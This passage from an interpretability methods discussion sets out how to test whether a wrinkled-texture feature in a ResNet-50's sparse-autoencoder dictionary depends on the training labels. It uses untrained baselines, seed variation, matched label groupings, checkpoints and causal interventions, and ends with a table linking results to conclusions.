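The views differ partly because people use "feature" to mean different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes the many definitions to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Two networks could both carry information about texture, with its strength depending on how each was trained, while their dictionaries divide that information into different items.

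Researchers still disagree about whether, in practice, a catalogue of one network's features can replace an examination of another network. Current evidence supports this only for strong, common features of similarly trained models, which are the features least likely to reveal an effect of supervision. Researchers comparing training regimes therefore need to examine each network. They can't rely on matching items between two models' dictionaries, which, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, have no built-in correspondence.

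### Testing a "texture" feature

Suppose a researcher trains a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and finds a dictionary item that responds to elephant skin, tree bark and dried mud. The item seems to represent wrinkled texture, and the researcher suspects that the network learned it because the labels are fine-grained.

To look for the feature in other networks, the researcher has to define it without reference to the item. One way is to make pictures of the same objects with wrinkled and smooth surfaces, so that texture varies independently of shape, colour and background. If the item responds to smooth grey surfaces as much as to wrinkled ones, it was wrong to describe it as a wrinkle feature. If the item passes this test, the researcher can use the same pictures to measure probe accuracy and variance explained in every network, at every layer.

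Next, the researcher should compare the trained network with an untrained one. Hermann and Lampinen could decode texture from untrained networks at above-chance levels, so a successful probe on the trained network means little by itself. Shi and colleagues report that probes on an untrained chess model identified castling rights with a score of 0.89, probably because castling rights are related to how far the game has progressed. The researcher should also fit a dictionary to the untrained ResNet and see whether the dictionary's items get equally convincing descriptions.

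Random seeds can affect both the autoencoder and the network it is trained on, so each needs its own test. Training several autoencoders on the original network shows whether a dictionary item depends on the autoencoder's random initialization. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives a suitable protocol, which first discards items whose encoder and decoder directions barely agree and then applies Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. Training several ResNets on the same labels with different seeds shows how much the feature varies between training runs. If the share of variance explained by wrinkles ranges from 2% to 6% across five such networks, a difference of two points between label schemes could easily be chance.

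Replacing 1,000 labels with 20 also removes most of the network's outputs, which can weaken class-related features near the output whatever the labels mean. A better test compares two ways of grouping the classes into 20 labels, using the same photographs and the same number of pictures per label. One grouping gives wrinkled and smooth things different labels, while the other includes both in every label. This isolates the effect of how labels divide texture. A separate comparison with the 1,000-class network can then test the effect of label granularity.

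Researchers should repeat the measurements at several checkpoints and compare the networks both after equal numbers of training steps and at equal accuracy. Järve and colleagues' results are a reason to check every layer at each checkpoint, since a feature that seems to disappear may have moved to an earlier layer.

The last test is whether the network uses the feature causally. If it uses the wrinkle direction, reducing activity along that direction for the photograph of a cat with elephant skin should make "elephant" less likely and "cat" more likely. Doing the same with a random direction of the same length should have much less effect. The reduction should be scaled to each network's own difference in activity between wrinkled and smooth pictures, because a fixed reduction is relatively larger in a network with weaker activity. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026)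 describes an apparent scaling law for causal effects that turned out to be an artefact of the intervention's units and an arbitrary choice of setting.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Probes decode wrinkles equally well from the untrained network | The architecture and the pictures make wrinkles decodable, so the probe is no evidence of learning |
| The item reappears in most dictionaries of the original network | The item is stable for this network and this method |
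| The items change between seeds but span the same subspace | The subspace is reproducible, but the item isn't a natural unit |
| Wrinkles are decodable in only some networks with the same labels | The labels alone don't determine whether the feature develops |
| Wrinkles are equally decodable under both 20-label schemes but differ in variance by more than the seeds do | The label scheme changes feature strength |
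| Under one scheme, neither linear nor nonlinear probes beat the untrained network at any layer | The label scheme affects whether training makes wrinkles more decodable |
| A difference between schemes closes with more training | The label scheme affects timing |
| A difference remains after accuracy and variance have levelled off | The effect lasts for at least this length of training |
| The same relative intervention changes answers under only one scheme, and a search finds no second copy | The label scheme changes causal use |

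Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that some information is present in the network's activity, and the highest is that an explanation correctly predicts the effects of new interventions. Even a clean result in the last row would not reach the highest level, because it would show that the network uses wrinkles to tell cats from elephants but not how it detects wrinkles or combines them with shape.

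The procedure also starts from a feature found in the 1,000-class network, so it would miss any feature that only the coarse-label network has. The search has to start from both networks. Mistakes that only one network makes are a good place to start, because they don't depend on feature strength.

Compute limits how many dictionaries a research group can train. Three label schemes, five seeds and ten checkpoints give 150 trained networks, and five dictionaries for each would make 750 for a single layer. Probes take much less compute, so it makes sense to use them at every checkpoint and train dictionaries only for the final ones. Training each dictionary on less data would also save compute, but Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that this would do the most harm where the comparison needs accuracy. Their small-data dictionaries often reconstructed activity almost as well as the full ones,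 but few of their items matched.
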